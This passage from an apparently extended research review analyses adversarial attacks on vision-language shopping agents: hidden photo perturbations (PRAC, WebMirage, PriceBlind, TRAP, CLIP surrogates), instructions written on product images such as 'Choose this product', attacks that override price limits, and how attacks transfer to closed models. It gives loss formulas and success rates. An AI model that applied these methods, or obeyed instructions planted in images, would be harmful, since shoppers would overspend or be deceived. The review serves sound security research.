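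| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Own gradients, original start | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Own gradients, random start | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP surrogates | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports attack success rates of 52.6% to 66.9% against LLaVA-1.5 and 6.5% to 15.5% against Qwen2.5-VL. These figures are 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so they include mistakes the agents also made with the original photos. The attacks lowered the rate of correct purchases by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and by 5 to 14 points for Qwen2.5-VL.

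The paper defines success as the agent buying the product the attacker chose, but its calculation counts any wrong purchase as a success. In one of its examples, the perturbed photo showed a sweatshirt, the user asked for pants, and the agent bought a golf bag. The attack disrupted the purchase but earned the sweatshirt's seller nothing. The results are therefore better evidence about disrupting purchases than about promoting a chosen product.

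LLaVA-1.5 was vulnerable to the third attack because its CLIP encoder was one of the four surrogates. The attacker therefore had the part of the agent that processes the photo, though not the rest. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, so the same perturbation had to transfer to it. It also processes images at higher resolution than LLaVA-1.5, which may have helped it read the product names and rely less on the photos.

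Paredes La Torre concludes that the two model families differ in their resistance to attack. They clearly differed against these three attacks, but other results give good reason to doubt that Qwen models are resistant in general. WebMirage succeeded against the earlier Qwen2-VL in 92.5% of tasks, and PRAC steered the later Qwen3-VL in most trials at half the budget. The generation between them is probably not much safer.

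The two attacks that used Qwen2.5-VL's own gradients also did worse than the one that relied on surrogates. An attacker with the real model should be able to do at least as well as one without it, so these attacks were probably much weaker than they could have been. The paper doesn't describe averaging over positions or competing listings, which made a large difference to the direct attack in Seip and Hein's shop.

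The task was also harder to subvert than in Seip and Hein's shop, where every product suited the request. Buying a golf bag or a sweatshirt would be an obvious mistake for an agent told to buy pants. Qwen2.5-VL may have resisted partly because the request ruled out the other products.

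## Whether a photo can override a stated price limit

Most of the high selection rates so far come from pages where every listing suited the request. Seip and Hein's lodging page showed prices, but the user set no limit, so any of the eight places was acceptable. In such cases, the attack only changes which acceptable option the agent picks. To override a price limit, it would have to make the agent buy, for example, a $500 coffee machine for someone who asked for one under $50.

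A photo that overrides a price limit does more harm than one that breaks a tie between two acceptable products, because the user spends money they had said they didn't want to spend. Overriding the limit should also be harder. Suppose again that the agent gives each listing a score and that a perturbation adds b to the score of the seller's listing. If the agent discards everything over $50 before it compares the rest, it won't choose the $500 machine, however large b is. If the agent only subtracts a penalty c for exceeding the limit, a large enough b can cancel the penalty. A VLM's design doesn't force it to discard first, so only experiments can show which of these an agent does.

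Without an attack, agents almost always keep to simple price limits. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on pages of eight products, only one of which was within the user's budget. The budget was $25 for a fitness watch and $10 for toilet paper. Six models never failed in 100 trials, and the seventh, Claude Sonnet 3.5, failed 4% of the time.

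### PriceBlind

The main evidence that a photo can defeat a price requirement comes from Qian and Kang. Their method, PriceBlind, perturbs the photo of an expensive product within a budget of 8/255 and minimises the sum of two losses:

click loss + 1.5 × cheapness loss

The click loss is low when the agent's model is likely to write the screen coordinates of the expensive product. The cheapness loss depends on the embeddings of the altered photo x′ and the original photo x:

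1 − sim(x′, c) + 0.5 × sim(x′, x)

Here c is the average embedding of 500 photos of goods that cost less than $20, such as pens, plastic containers and cleaning supplies. The loss therefore pulls the photo towards cheap goods and away from its original appearance.

Qian and Kang say that the aim is to weaken the link between a luxury item's appearance and the high price beside it, not literally to make the item look cheap. It is hard to tell these two effects apart, because they don't report the models' descriptions of the altered photos.

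The test used 200 scenarios with layouts from Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each scenario had one product at $10 to $50 and another at $200 to $2,000, and the user gave an instruction such as "buy the cheapest". A wrong choice would cost the user at least $150 extra. The agents, Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent, operate phone apps by looking at screenshots and tapping. They ran on Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.6, and the attacker used the same two model families to compute the perturbations.

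The table shows how often Mobile-Agent-v2 picked the expensive product.

| Change to the page | Expensive product picked |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Random noise, same budget | 7% |
| "Best Deal" written on the photo | 32% |
| Pop-up | 45% |
| Click loss only | 45% |
| Cheapness loss only | 39% |
| Both losses (PriceBlind) | 82% |

AppAgent picked the expensive product 79% of the time under the full attack, also against 4% without it.

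With two products on the page, an agent that couldn't read the prices and chose at random would pick the expensive one half the time. Each loss used alone produces a rate below 50%, so those results could come from a perturbation that only confuses the agent. Confusion alone can't explain the 82% rate, because an agent would have to prefer the expensive product to choose it that often.

The effect is also surprisingly large. PriceBlind multiplied the odds of picking the product by about 110, although this figure is imprecise because the 4% represents only eight scenarios. PRAC, the attention attack, multiplied the odds by about 20 on pages with no requirement to overcome. It used 3,000 rounds of optimisation, compared with 50 for PriceBlind. PriceBlind's task was easier in one respect, since the attacker knew exactly where the product would appear.

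Another comparison in the paper makes the cheapness loss's contribution harder to estimate. Two standard gradient attacks without that loss reached 65% and 69% on the same benchmark. Qian and Kang don't say what these attacks optimised. If they targeted the click, it is odd that PriceBlind's click loss alone reached only 45%, since PriceBlind uses the same optimisation techniques. In that case, the cheapness loss would add 13 points to the better attack's result, rather than 37 points to the click loss's.

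### Three kinds of faulty reasoning

Qian and Kang call the underlying weakness "visual dominance hallucination", meaning that the model trusts a product's appearance over the price it has read. They examined the agents' written reasoning in successful attacks and sorted it into three patterns:

- In 45% of the cases they inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but explained it away. One agent wrote that a $499 item looked like the basic option or a better-value package.
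- In 30%, the agent ignored the price and chose the expensive product because it looked like the most basic model.
- In 25%, the agent matched a price to the wrong product.

Only the first pattern is a clear case of a photo overriding a price limit. In the third, the agent may have followed its instructions but used the wrong numbers. If the inspected cases were typical, the first pattern would account for about 37% of all scenarios, less than half of the headline figure. But the inspection wasn't systematic, and the paper doesn't report how many cases it covered.

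A model's stated reason may also have little to do with what caused its choice, as Qian and Kang acknowledge. Allouah and colleagues found similar explanations when nobody had altered a photo. They showed models eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, without telling the models to save money. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper product 64% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 9% of the time. Some explanations treated all the prices as the same. Others mentioned the lower price but attributed it to a display error or a temporary discount, or gave a preference for the standard price. Models can evidently explain away a lower price without a perturbation, so these explanations aren't evidence of how a perturbation works.

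### Attention to the price

In Qwen-VL, the attack raised the share of attention on visual input from 32% to 58%. It lowered the share on the price text from 28% to 11% and the share on everything else from 40% to 31%. If the price text and everything else had lost attention in proportion to their original shares, the price text would have kept about 17%. Its larger drop supports the claim that the attack weakens the influence of the price in particular.

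Qian and Kang also give a rough mathematical argument. A model calculates attention by comparing a query vector q, for the word it is writing, with a key vector for each part of its input. If the perturbation changes the photo's key vector by Δ and nothing else moves much, the photo gets more attention than the price when

q·Δ > √d × log(price attention / photo attention)

where d is the length of the vectors and the attention values are those before the attack. On average, though, visual input already received more attention than the price text on unaltered pages, 32% against 28%. The logarithm is then negative, so the condition holds even if Δ is zero. Yet the agent chose correctly 96% of the time on those pages. These are averages over many vectors, so the comparison is loose, but it does suggest that visual input can get more attention than the price without changing the decision.

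The published attention shares don't separate the altered photo from the rest of the visual input, or successful attacks from failed ones. If attention shifted just as much when the attack failed, the shift couldn't explain the successes. A better test would restore attention to the price text while leaving the altered photo in place, then check whether the agent goes back to the cheap product. Qian and Kang didn't run this test, and they describe their measurements as supporting evidence rather than proof of a cause.

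### What an ordinary seller would lack

PriceBlind's attacker has to know where the product will appear, and an ordinary seller usually doesn't. In a shop that reorders its results, only the cheapness loss would still help, and it reached just 39% on its own.

Testing on a page with only two products also makes the attack look stronger. Under the scoring model above, an attack that beats one cheap rival 82% of the time would win about 39% of the time against seven equally attractive cheap rivals. That would still be alarming, since the rate without an attack would be below 1%. But real agents may not follow the model, and nobody seems to have tested PriceBlind on a page with more products.

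The effect also shrinks when the agent has the page's text. In a preliminary check, the attack's success rate fell from 82% with a screenshot alone to 52% with the screenshot and the page's underlying text. With the text alone it was 13%, which the photo can't have caused because the agent never received it. Qian and Kang report no rate without an attack for this kind of agent, so some of the 13% may be ordinary error. They also found that a separate price check before the agent acts stops most of the attacks.

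The main experiment asked for the cheapest product, which requires comparing prices but sets no limit. In a supplementary test with other wordings, the attack succeeded about 68% of the time for "strictly under $50", 91% for a "budget-friendly option" and 95% for "the best deal ASAP". The last two are poor tests of whether a photo can override a requirement, because a $300 coffee machine might really be the best deal on the page. Without the rate with unaltered photos, we also can't tell how often the agents would have chosen it anyway. The 68% is therefore the closest to a direct answer about price limits, but it comes from a side experiment on old models.

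Qwen-VL-Chat dates from 2023 and LLaVA-1.6 from early 2024. Qian and Kang had less success attacking closed models, which were also from 2024. Newer open models often use different vision encoders. In another preliminary check, the success rate fell from 82% with a CLIP encoder to 45% with a SigLIP encoder, the family used in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. That check doesn't show how a newer model would behave if the attacker computed the perturbation directly on it.

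### Requests that turn on facts

WebMirage's home-services tasks offer a partial comparison, because they often depend on facts such as a babysitter's experience. The attack succeeded from the first request to the completed booking in 65% to 76% of these tasks, depending on the model, compared with 87% to 95% of retail tasks.

The home-services listings also had smaller photos, and the effect of photo size is large enough that it might explain the whole gap. The gap therefore doesn't establish that requirements protect the agent, even a little.

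These tasks also don't show the attack breaking a requirement. WebMirage generally promotes one of several listings that could satisfy the request, and the paper doesn't say that the promoted babysitters lacked experience. Results for softer price requests are ambiguous in the same way. One example task asks for a brightly coloured guitar that is "not too expensive", and Han and colleagues tried 30 rewordings of it, including "affordable" and "under budget". Across all the tasks they reworded, the attack's average success rate fell only from 94.1% to 89.8%. This shows that the attack still usually works when requests are reworded, but it would be evidence about price limits only if the promoted products had been too expensive, which the paper doesn't report.

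WebMirage's low mis-trigger rate, at most 3%, is more informative. Its perturbation won nearly every contest between suitable listings but did very little for an irrelevant one. This result fits better with an agent that discards unsuitable listings before comparing the rest. However, WebMirage optimised its photos for requests that the listing could satisfy, so an attacker who optimised them to make the agent ignore a requirement might do better.

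### A test in a live shop

No later paper appears to have repeated the price attack on current models. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on price constraints without any attack. The models had to assemble 291 orders in a simulated shop, choosing several compatible products and the best coupons while keeping the final payment within a budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning on had the highest budget compliance, at 87.3%. GPT-5.5 reached 86.3% with reasoning and 61.9% without. Some failures may be underspending, because some tasks set a price range instead of a maximum. Even so, an agent can exceed a budget on a complicated order without being attacked, so a live test would need to measure this ordinary error rate.

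A convincing test would give a current agent a numerical price limit, such as "under $50", in a shop with many listings, at least one of which meets the limit. The researchers would upload the altered photo as a seller does, so that the shop resizes and compresses it, without knowing where it would appear. Han and colleagues' tests on real websites skipped the upload. The attack would succeed if the agent completed an order whose total, including delivery, exceeded the limit. The researchers would also need to run the same requests with the original photo and with random noise of equal strength.

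After each purchase, the researchers could ask the agent what the product cost. The answer would distinguish an agent that misread the price as $45 from one that read it correctly as $500 and let something override the limit. They should also vary how far the product exceeds the limit. The expensive products in PriceBlind's test cost at least four times as much as the cheap ones, but a seller with a $54 kettle has more to gain from getting past a user's $50 limit than a seller with a $500 one, and the agent may be more likely to accept a small excess.

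The test can be small. If agents broke the limit on 2% of orders with the original photo and 10% with the altered one, about 140 orders with each photo would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

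## Visible edits: restaged photos, generated images and text on the picture

Sellers can also steer shopping agents with edits that anyone can see. A seller might move a kettle from a white background into a sunny kitchen, have a generative model redraw the photo, or add text to it. These edits need no gradients, and some work on closed commercial models, which PRAC's hidden noise hardly affected. They are also harder to condemn, because sellers have long made products look attractive to people.

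### Inferring a model's taste from its choices

*Visual Persuasion*, by researchers at MIT, Dartmouth College and BITS Pilani, borrows the idea of revealed preference from economics. The researchers show a model two photos and record which product it recommends, rather than asking it to state a preference. They assume that each photo has a hidden utility, which works like the scores in the choice formula given earlier. If the utilities are equal, each photo has a 50% chance of winning, and a photo whose utility is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. If a backpack wins more comparisons after its photo is edited, the edit has raised the photo's utility. The researchers ask about every pair twice, in opposite orders, and set aside the pairs where the order changes the answer.

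They used 100 product photos from 20 categories, along with 100 photos each of hotels, houses and job candidates. An image editor from Google, nicknamed Nano Banana, made the edits from written instructions. The basic instruction was to make the product more appealing to shoppers and keep the product itself exactly unchanged. Three search methods then tried to improve on the result by adding to this instruction:

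- VisualTextGrad has a language model criticise the instruction and rewrite it. It never compares two finished photos.
- VisualFeedbackDescent keeps the best photo so far and replaces it only when a judge prefers a new one in both orders.
- Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO) puts two edited photos before three judges, who explain what would have made them choose the loser. A language model turns this feedback into several new instructions, and the best resulting photo takes the loser's place. The contest ends when the judges are about evenly split.

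Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge in all three. A seller could run any of these searches through ordinary commercial APIs.

### How much the edits helped

The researchers tested the photos on nine VLMs and on people. The table shows how often each version won its comparisons when CVPO was the search method, averaged over all four kinds of photo. If the edits made no difference, every win rate would be 50%.

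| Who chose | Original | Basic edit | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

The basic edit accounts for 58% to 70% of the total gain on each of the nine models, so a seller can get most of the benefit from one request to an image editor, without running a search. The search also didn't require knowing which model the agent used, since Gemini 3 Flash judged all the candidates and the winning photos worked about as well on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba.

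The effect on products seems to be smaller than these averages. In a follow-up with new product photos, the originals won 35.9% of their comparisons and the basic edits won 55.9%. The models also saw only two photos, with no titles, prices or reviews. In Du and colleagues' ranking test, which included the text, AI-polished listings rose only 0.3 places on average.

### The edits that won

To find out what the searches had changed, the researchers had a model describe the differences between each original image and its final version. Software then grouped similar descriptions, summarised each group and merged the summaries into broader themes.

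For products, the searches mostly replaced plain backgrounds with furnished rooms, gardens or city streets. They added late-afternoon light, props such as plants, textiles, laptops and copper cookware, and hands or human models using the product. Some edits opened the product to show its contents, such as cash and credit cards, and a few added sparkles or a starry sky.

When the researchers combined all these themes into one instruction, the resulting product photos did worse than the basic edit. Guidelines written separately for each category did better, at 59.2% against 55.9% for the basic edit, though that difference could be due to chance. The features that make a product attractive to a model apparently differ between categories such as backpacks and beds.

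The editor also sometimes changed the product itself. The changes found by VisualFeedbackDescent included promotional text, logos and different materials. The researchers asked people to match original photos with their CVPO versions. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 of 400 pairs, and only one of those pairs showed a product, a steel frying pan that closely resembled another in the set. This shows that the products remained recognisable, but not that they were unchanged, since a shopper can still recognise a bag whose leather has become smoother or whose colour has shifted.

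### Where people and models part ways

People also preferred the edited photos. In the experiment behind the last row of the table, 64 people made 1,920 choices. For products alone, they chose the originals 38.0% of the time and CVPO's final versions 60.4% of the time. Much of the effect is therefore a preference that models share with people, which is unsurprising because the models were trained on pictures and text that people made.

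Models and people no longer agree when the final photos from the three search methods compete with one another. GPT-5 Mini chose CVPO's photos 77% of the time and VisualTextGrad's 19%. All nine models ranked VisualTextGrad last, choosing its photos between 13% and 31% of the time. People were almost indifferent, choosing CVPO's photos 52% of the time, VisualTextGrad's 51% and VisualFeedbackDescent's 48%. For products, they slightly favoured VisualTextGrad.

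People didn't share the models' strong preference for one method's final photos over another's, even though they could see every change. The human sample was small, with 50 people making 1,600 choices, but it was large enough to reveal a gap close to the size of the models' gap. CVPO and VisualFeedbackDescent let a model compare finished photos, while VisualTextGrad doesn't, and these comparisons most likely led the search to features that appeal to models in particular. The search still had some effect on people, who chose VisualFeedbackDescent's final photos in 68.4% of comparisons, against 55.6% for the basic edit.

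### TRAP: redrawing the photo to carry a meaning

TRAP, the method of Kang and colleagues, also produces a new picture, but it works on the photo's embedding. The attacker chooses a phrase such as "premium quality", and the method adjusts the photo's CLIP embedding e to make the following total as small as possible:

λ₁ × visual difference + λ₂ × (1 − sim(e, phrase)) + λ₃ × identity difference

The λs are weights. The visual difference measures how different the new picture looks from the original. For the identity difference, a small network separates the features related to the phrase from those that distinguish this particular object, and the method penalises changes to the distinguishing features.

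Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, then turns the embedding into a picture. A diffusion model creates images by removing noise in small steps. Here it starts from a noisy copy of the original photo, and the more noise in that copy, the more the result can differ from the real product.

Another network maps the regions that matter most. Kang and colleagues say that the map concentrates the edits in those regions, but their formula averages it to a single number, which can change the strength of the edit but not its location.

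After each round of 20 adjustments, the agent's model chooses 100 times between the new picture and three competitors, shown in random order. The search stops once the model picks the new picture at least 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, or after 20 rounds. The reported 100% success rate on LLaVA-1.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1 uses the same threshold, though Kang and colleagues also report high success with stricter ones. Without the optimisation, Stable Diffusion's redrawn pictures succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time.

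Seip and Hein tried TRAP in their shop of five fashion products. The table shows the selection rates. The rows for individual models were calculated from the published results. The last column shows the rates for a written instruction on the photo.

| Agent's model | Original photo | TRAP | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 20.3% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.9% | 20.1% | 41.1% |
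| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 17.1% | 22.6% |
| EvoCUA (8B) | 20.8% | 17.9% | 38.0% |
| Average | 20.7% | 17.6% | 35.5% |

TRAP lowered the selection rate on all four models. The largest drop, from about 20% to about 12%, came when Qwen3-VL had to explain its choice. When Qwen3-VL gave no reasons, TRAP made almost no difference. The rate was 19.6% with TRAP and 20.2% with the original photos.

Seip and Hein attribute the poor result to the pictures, which often looked unnatural. The quality of the original photos probably matters too. Kang and colleagues began with everyday photos they had deliberately made worse, so the method had obvious damage to repair. A shop photo is already clean and well lit, and an older image generator can easily spoil it.

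TRAP also faced different competitors in the shop. According to Seip and Hein, its original competitors were generated pictures, all made from one description and joined in a strip, and the model only had to answer with a letter. In the shop, the redrawn product appeared on a full web page beside photographs of real products. The original search could also test a picture repeatedly against the competitors it had to beat, but the competitors in the shop were new.

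Seip and Hein's replication may have weakened TRAP by using a caption of the product as the target phrase, since a plain description gives the agent less reason to prefer a product than "premium quality" would. But they also set a stricter standard than the original by making the search continue until the picture beat chance by 20 percentage points.

TRAP's failure in the shop is better evidence about its tools than about generated images in general. The edited photos in *Visual Persuasion* were also generated, and they did steer agents. *Visual Persuasion* used a much newer editor that mostly kept the product intact, and it had a model compare the finished pictures.

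### Writing on the photo

The crudest visible edit is to write on a product's photo that the agent should choose that product. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 34 possible attacks on agents that operate phones. The attacker controls a small part of the screen and doesn't know which phone or agent the user has, or what the user asked for. The attacker's goals can include raising sales of a product the user dislikes, and the methods can include pictures that contain readable text.

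Yang and colleagues considered it proven that readable text and pictures could manipulate such an agent's preferences. They rated invisible noise as hard to implement because it was unclear whether noise could disrupt a large model's reasoning. PRAC and WebMirage have since shown that it can, at least when the attacker has a copy of the model.

In Seip and Hein's shop, a short instruction to choose the product, placed in a pale box on the photo, raised the average selection rate by about 15 points, compared with 63 for PRAC's noise. The instruction worked best on Qwen3-VL when the model wrote out its reasons, with the selection rate reaching 55% for some prompts. It hardly affected Kimi-VL, which preferred the first product in the row too strongly for the instruction to change its choice, although PRAC overcame that preference.

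The agents may have been obeying the instruction, but they may also have taken it as a recommendation from the shop, or the box may simply have made the product stand out. A photo with an equally large box of neutral text would help separate these explanations, but Seip and Hein don't report testing one. They included the instruction for comparison and don't consider it a practical attack, since shoppers would notice it.

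Writing on the photo is at least easy. *MobileProbe* (2026), a newer test of phone agents, classes malicious text as an attack that a legitimate publisher can carry out without special access, which would include any seller who can upload a photo. *MobileInject* (2026) keeps the attacker's goal fixed and varies whether the attack uses a picture or text. A similar comparison in a shop would show how much a seller gains by putting a message in the photo instead of the description.

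### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

The definition of steering covers both a better-lit kettle and a fake Rolex, so it doesn't separate acceptable edits from manipulation. Three questions help tell them apart. Does the photo show the product truthfully? Would a human shopper see the same thing as the agent? Does the edit work by informing the agent or by exploiting an error?

Whether an edit informs the agent is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe an agent's reasons directly. One check is to imagine telling the agent exactly how the seller made the photo. The edit informs if the photo would still be a good reason to choose the product.

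| Edit | Truthful? | Same for a human? | Informs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lighting | Yes, if the colours stay accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Invented luxury setting | Usually | Yes | Very little |
| False award badge | No | Yes | No |
| Instruction to the agent | Yes | Only if people can read it | No |
| Hidden shift towards another brand | Yes, to the human eye | No | No |

Better lighting is legitimate when it reveals something real, such as the stitching on a bag. An agent told that the seller had improved the lighting would have no reason to choose differently. But the late-afternoon glow that won comparisons in *Visual Persuasion* can make a white shirt look cream, which misleads both people and agents.

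A false award badge might look exactly like a true one, so image analysis can't distinguish them, and someone has to check with whoever gives the award. Nobody seems to have tested award badges on their own, but related results suggest that they would influence agents' choices. In Qian and Kang's price test, writing "Best Deal" on the expensive product's photo raised its selection rate from 4% to 32%. In *biasing llm response with visual stimuli*, a 2024 forum post, researchers showed VLMs questions with one of the possible answers visually marked, and the models' answers shifted clearly towards it.

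Models may also give this kind of cue too much weight. Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, asked VLMs whether images persuasively supported particular messages. The models answered yes more often than people did, in many cases because they treated the presence of a persuasive cue as enough evidence. A gold emblem could have the same effect on a shopping agent whether or not an award exists.

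An instruction to the agent is manipulation even if the product is excellent and the photo accurate, because it gives no information about the product and works only if the agent mistakes the seller's words for those of someone it should obey. A visible instruction is easier for people to catch than a hidden one, but it is no better a reason to buy.

The hidden shift towards another brand is why it matters what a human would see. A person who compares the listing with the delivered watch will find nothing wrong, because the photo shows that watch, but the agent identifies it as a Rolex. A rule that only requires photos to look accurate to people would therefore miss the most deceptive edit in the table.

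Generated luxury settings are difficult to judge. A marble kitchen provides almost no information about the kettle standing in it, and an agent that knew the kitchen was generated should ignore it. But advertisers have long used such settings on people, and a shopper may want to see how a lamp would look in a pleasant room. The setting can be informative if the scale is right, but it can also mislead shoppers by making a small table look large enough for six.

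It would help to compare people's choices with the agent's. If a new background raises both selection rates equally, the agent has the same weakness as its user, and the seller is using ordinary marketing. If it raises the agent's rate far more, the extra sales come from a quirk of the model that the user doesn't share. The comparison of the three search methods suggests that this second effect is real and that sellers who optimise against a model will find it, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone.

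## Whether the attacks reach the agents people use

A seller who can't inspect a shopping agent's model has to compute the perturbation on another model and hope it works on the agent's model too. Published tests give conflicting results. Photos perturbed using one open model work almost as well on most closely related models, and photos perturbed using public CLIP encoders have misled commercial models from 2026. But in Seip and Hein's mock shop, perturbed photos barely changed the choices of two closed models, and photos perturbed using CLIP had no effect even on open models.

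The table lists the main results. The PRAC figures come from Seip and Hein, the WebMirage figures from Han and colleagues, the PriceBlind figures from Qian and Kang, and the Rolex result from Zhang and colleagues. The GPT-4.1 row shows the result of Jiang and colleagues' test of the photo alone. "Page" means the model saw the product as a thumbnail in a screenshot. The PRAC rates are averages over several sets of instructions for the agent.

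| Attack | Computed on | Tested on | Clean rate | Attacked rate | What the model saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAC | Qwen3-VL | PEARL and SEA-LION, fine-tuned from it | 20% | 87–88% | page, 5 products |
| PRAC | Qwen3-VL | Cosmos-Reason2, fine-tuned from it | 20% | 46% | page, 5 products |
| PRAC | GLM-4.6V | GLM-4.6V-FDM, fine-tuned from it | 22% | 80% | page, 5 products |
| PRAC | three open models at once | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22% | 25% | page, 5 products |
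| PRAC | three open models at once | GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 18% | page, 5 products |
| WebMirage | one open model | its close relatives | 0%, by design | 81–94% | page |
| WebMirage | one open model | other model families | 0%, by design | 5–24% | page |
| PriceBlind | Qwen-VL | three closed models of 2024 | 2% | 9–13% | page, 2 products |
| PriceBlind | Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | the same three | 2% | 35–41% | page, 2 products |
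| CLIP, towards praise | 4 CLIP encoders | four open models | 21% | 20% | page, 5 products |
| CLIP, towards common searches | 19 CLIP encoders | GPT-4.1 | 12% | 19% | page, 8 products |
| CLIP, towards a Rolex | several CLIP encoders | six models of 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 | 0 of 6 models | 6 of 6 models | two separate photos |

### Models with a common ancestor

Many companies would turn an open model into a product by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. A perturbation made for the original model would then have to work on the fine-tuned one. PRAC's selection rate on three fine-tuned models, PEARL, SEA-LION and GLM-4.6V-FDM, stayed within 2.6 points of its rate on the original model. On Cosmos-Reason2, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version, the rate fell by 37 points when the agent wrote out its reasoning and by 46 when it didn't.

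Seip and Hein suggest that transfer depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model, but they don't measure the change. They also found that when the agent reasoned, the visible text "Choose this product", which uses no perturbation, lost 21 points on Cosmos-Reason2. Part of PRAC's drop may therefore occur because photos influence this model less in general. This can't explain the whole drop, because when the agent gave no reasons, the text worked slightly better than before, while PRAC lost most of its effect.

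None of these four related models is known as a shopping agent. The computer-use model EvoCUA would have been a more relevant test, but Seip and Hein used it to compute perturbations.

A seller also doesn't need to guess which base model an agent uses. Seip and Hein made a single photo using Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL together. Agents picked the product 5 to 24 points less often than with a photo made for one model, but those running on SEA-LION still picked it 75% to 89% of the time, depending on their instructions, and those on GLM-4.6V-FDM 63% to 66%. One upload could therefore work on several kinds of agent, as long as their developers started from one of the models the seller used.

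The same photos failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. The selection rate rose by about two points on the Gemini model and fell by about three on the GPT model, and both changes are probably noise. Seip and Hein chose these models because they are among the smallest that Google and OpenAI offer, and so perhaps similar in size to the open ones. They report no results for the larger closed models, so the photos may work on those.

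WebMirage also shows that attacks transfer better within a model family than between families. Photos computed on CogVLM worked 93.5% of the time on CogAgent. Photos computed on Phi-3 Vision worked 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, so a version upgrade gives little protection. Between families, photos computed on Phi-3 Vision worked 4.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, and those computed on LLaVA-1.5 worked 23.8% of the time on OpenFlamingo.

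Han and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to write the attacker's command, a measure that can show effects too small to change the click. If their figures are averages per token, as in their optimisation, the probability of each token in the command rose from about 27% to 68% on OpenFlamingo and from about 18% to 89% on CogAgent. The perturbation therefore made OpenFlamingo more likely to write the command, but usually not by enough for the seller to win the click.

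### Closed models that did respond

PriceBlind is the only one of these attacks with a large measured effect on the purchases of closed models. Shown photos with hidden perturbations computed on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6, GPT-4o picked the expensive product in 41% of scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 35%. Visible tricks worked less often, with a pop-up succeeding in 18% to 22% of scenarios and the words "Best Deal" in 13% to 19%.

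These rates come from a simplified test in which the model received one screenshot and had to answer with the coordinates of its choice, without navigating a shop or completing an order. The attacker also knew the page layout. All three rates are below the 50% expected from a random choice between two products, so on these models the attack may only have made the prices harder to use.

Better evidence about closed models comes from a task unrelated to shopping. Zhang and colleagues perturbed eight photographs of famous historical events, such as the moon landing, towards the words "fake news", then asked six models five times per photo whether the event was real. GPT-5.4 called the event fake in 67.5% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. There are no rates for the original photos, but these models would be very unlikely to call such famous events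 fake this often without an attack.

An attacker can therefore change what closed models perceive without access to them. Whether that changes what an agent buys is less certain.

### Explaining the conflict

The results of the Rolex and clothes-shop attacks are the hardest to reconcile. Both attacks used public CLIP encoders and a perturbation budget of 8/255, but the Rolex attack reversed the recommendations of all six commercial models, while the clothes-shop attack did not change the choices of four open models.

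One difference between the attacks is their target. Zhang and colleagues moved the image of the watch towards a picture of a Rolex, whereas the attack in the shop moved the image of a t-shirt towards phrases such as "well-designed T-Shirt" and away from "cheaply-made T-Shirt". Earlier work found that pictures make better targets overall, but attacks with text targets can also transfer, since the "fake news" experiment used one and still misled GPT-5.4. Nobody has compared the two kinds of target in the same shop.

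The target's content may matter more than its format, although this is conjecture. A photo of a decent t-shirt already fits the words "well-designed T-Shirt", so moving it closer to them changes little. A Rolex is a different product, worth about 200 times as much as the watch on sale. Seip and Hein interpret the null result as confirmation that CLIP embeddings don't transfer to these models, but they report only the agents' choices. The agents may have seen a slightly better t-shirt and still preferred another one.

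Direct tests show that using more surrogates helps. Wu and colleagues' photos misled GPT-4V far more often when made with several CLIP models instead of one. Adding LLaVA-1.6 to Qwen-VL roughly tripled PriceBlind's success on the closed models. The cause of that second increase is somewhat uncertain, because Qian and Kang give no result for LLaVA-1.6 alone, and it may simply resemble the closed models more than Qwen-VL does. Using several surrogates is also not enough by itself, since PRAC used three and failed on both closed models tested.

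Photo size could also explain some of the conflict. In the clothes shop, each photo measured 157 by 220 pixels on the page. Qwen3-VL makes one vector from each 32-by-32-pixel square, so each photo produced about 34 vectors. The model received the watch photos as separate images, without a surrounding page. But PRAC worked at the same thumbnail size as the clothes photos, so a perturbation can work in a thumbnail when the attacker computes it for that page and model.

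Experiments have confirmed that image size affects attacks computed on the agent's own model. The evidence is weaker for photos computed on CLIP. Wu and colleagues' attack did much worse with a small image next to accurate text than with a large image and no text, but they changed the size and the text together. Seip and Hein also optimised the CLIP photos at 180 pixels, close to their size on the page, so the loss of fine detail is probably not the main problem. The ChatGPT Atlas demonstration is weak evidence that a thumbnail can also work on a closed model, because it used a single page and gave no rate for unaltered images.

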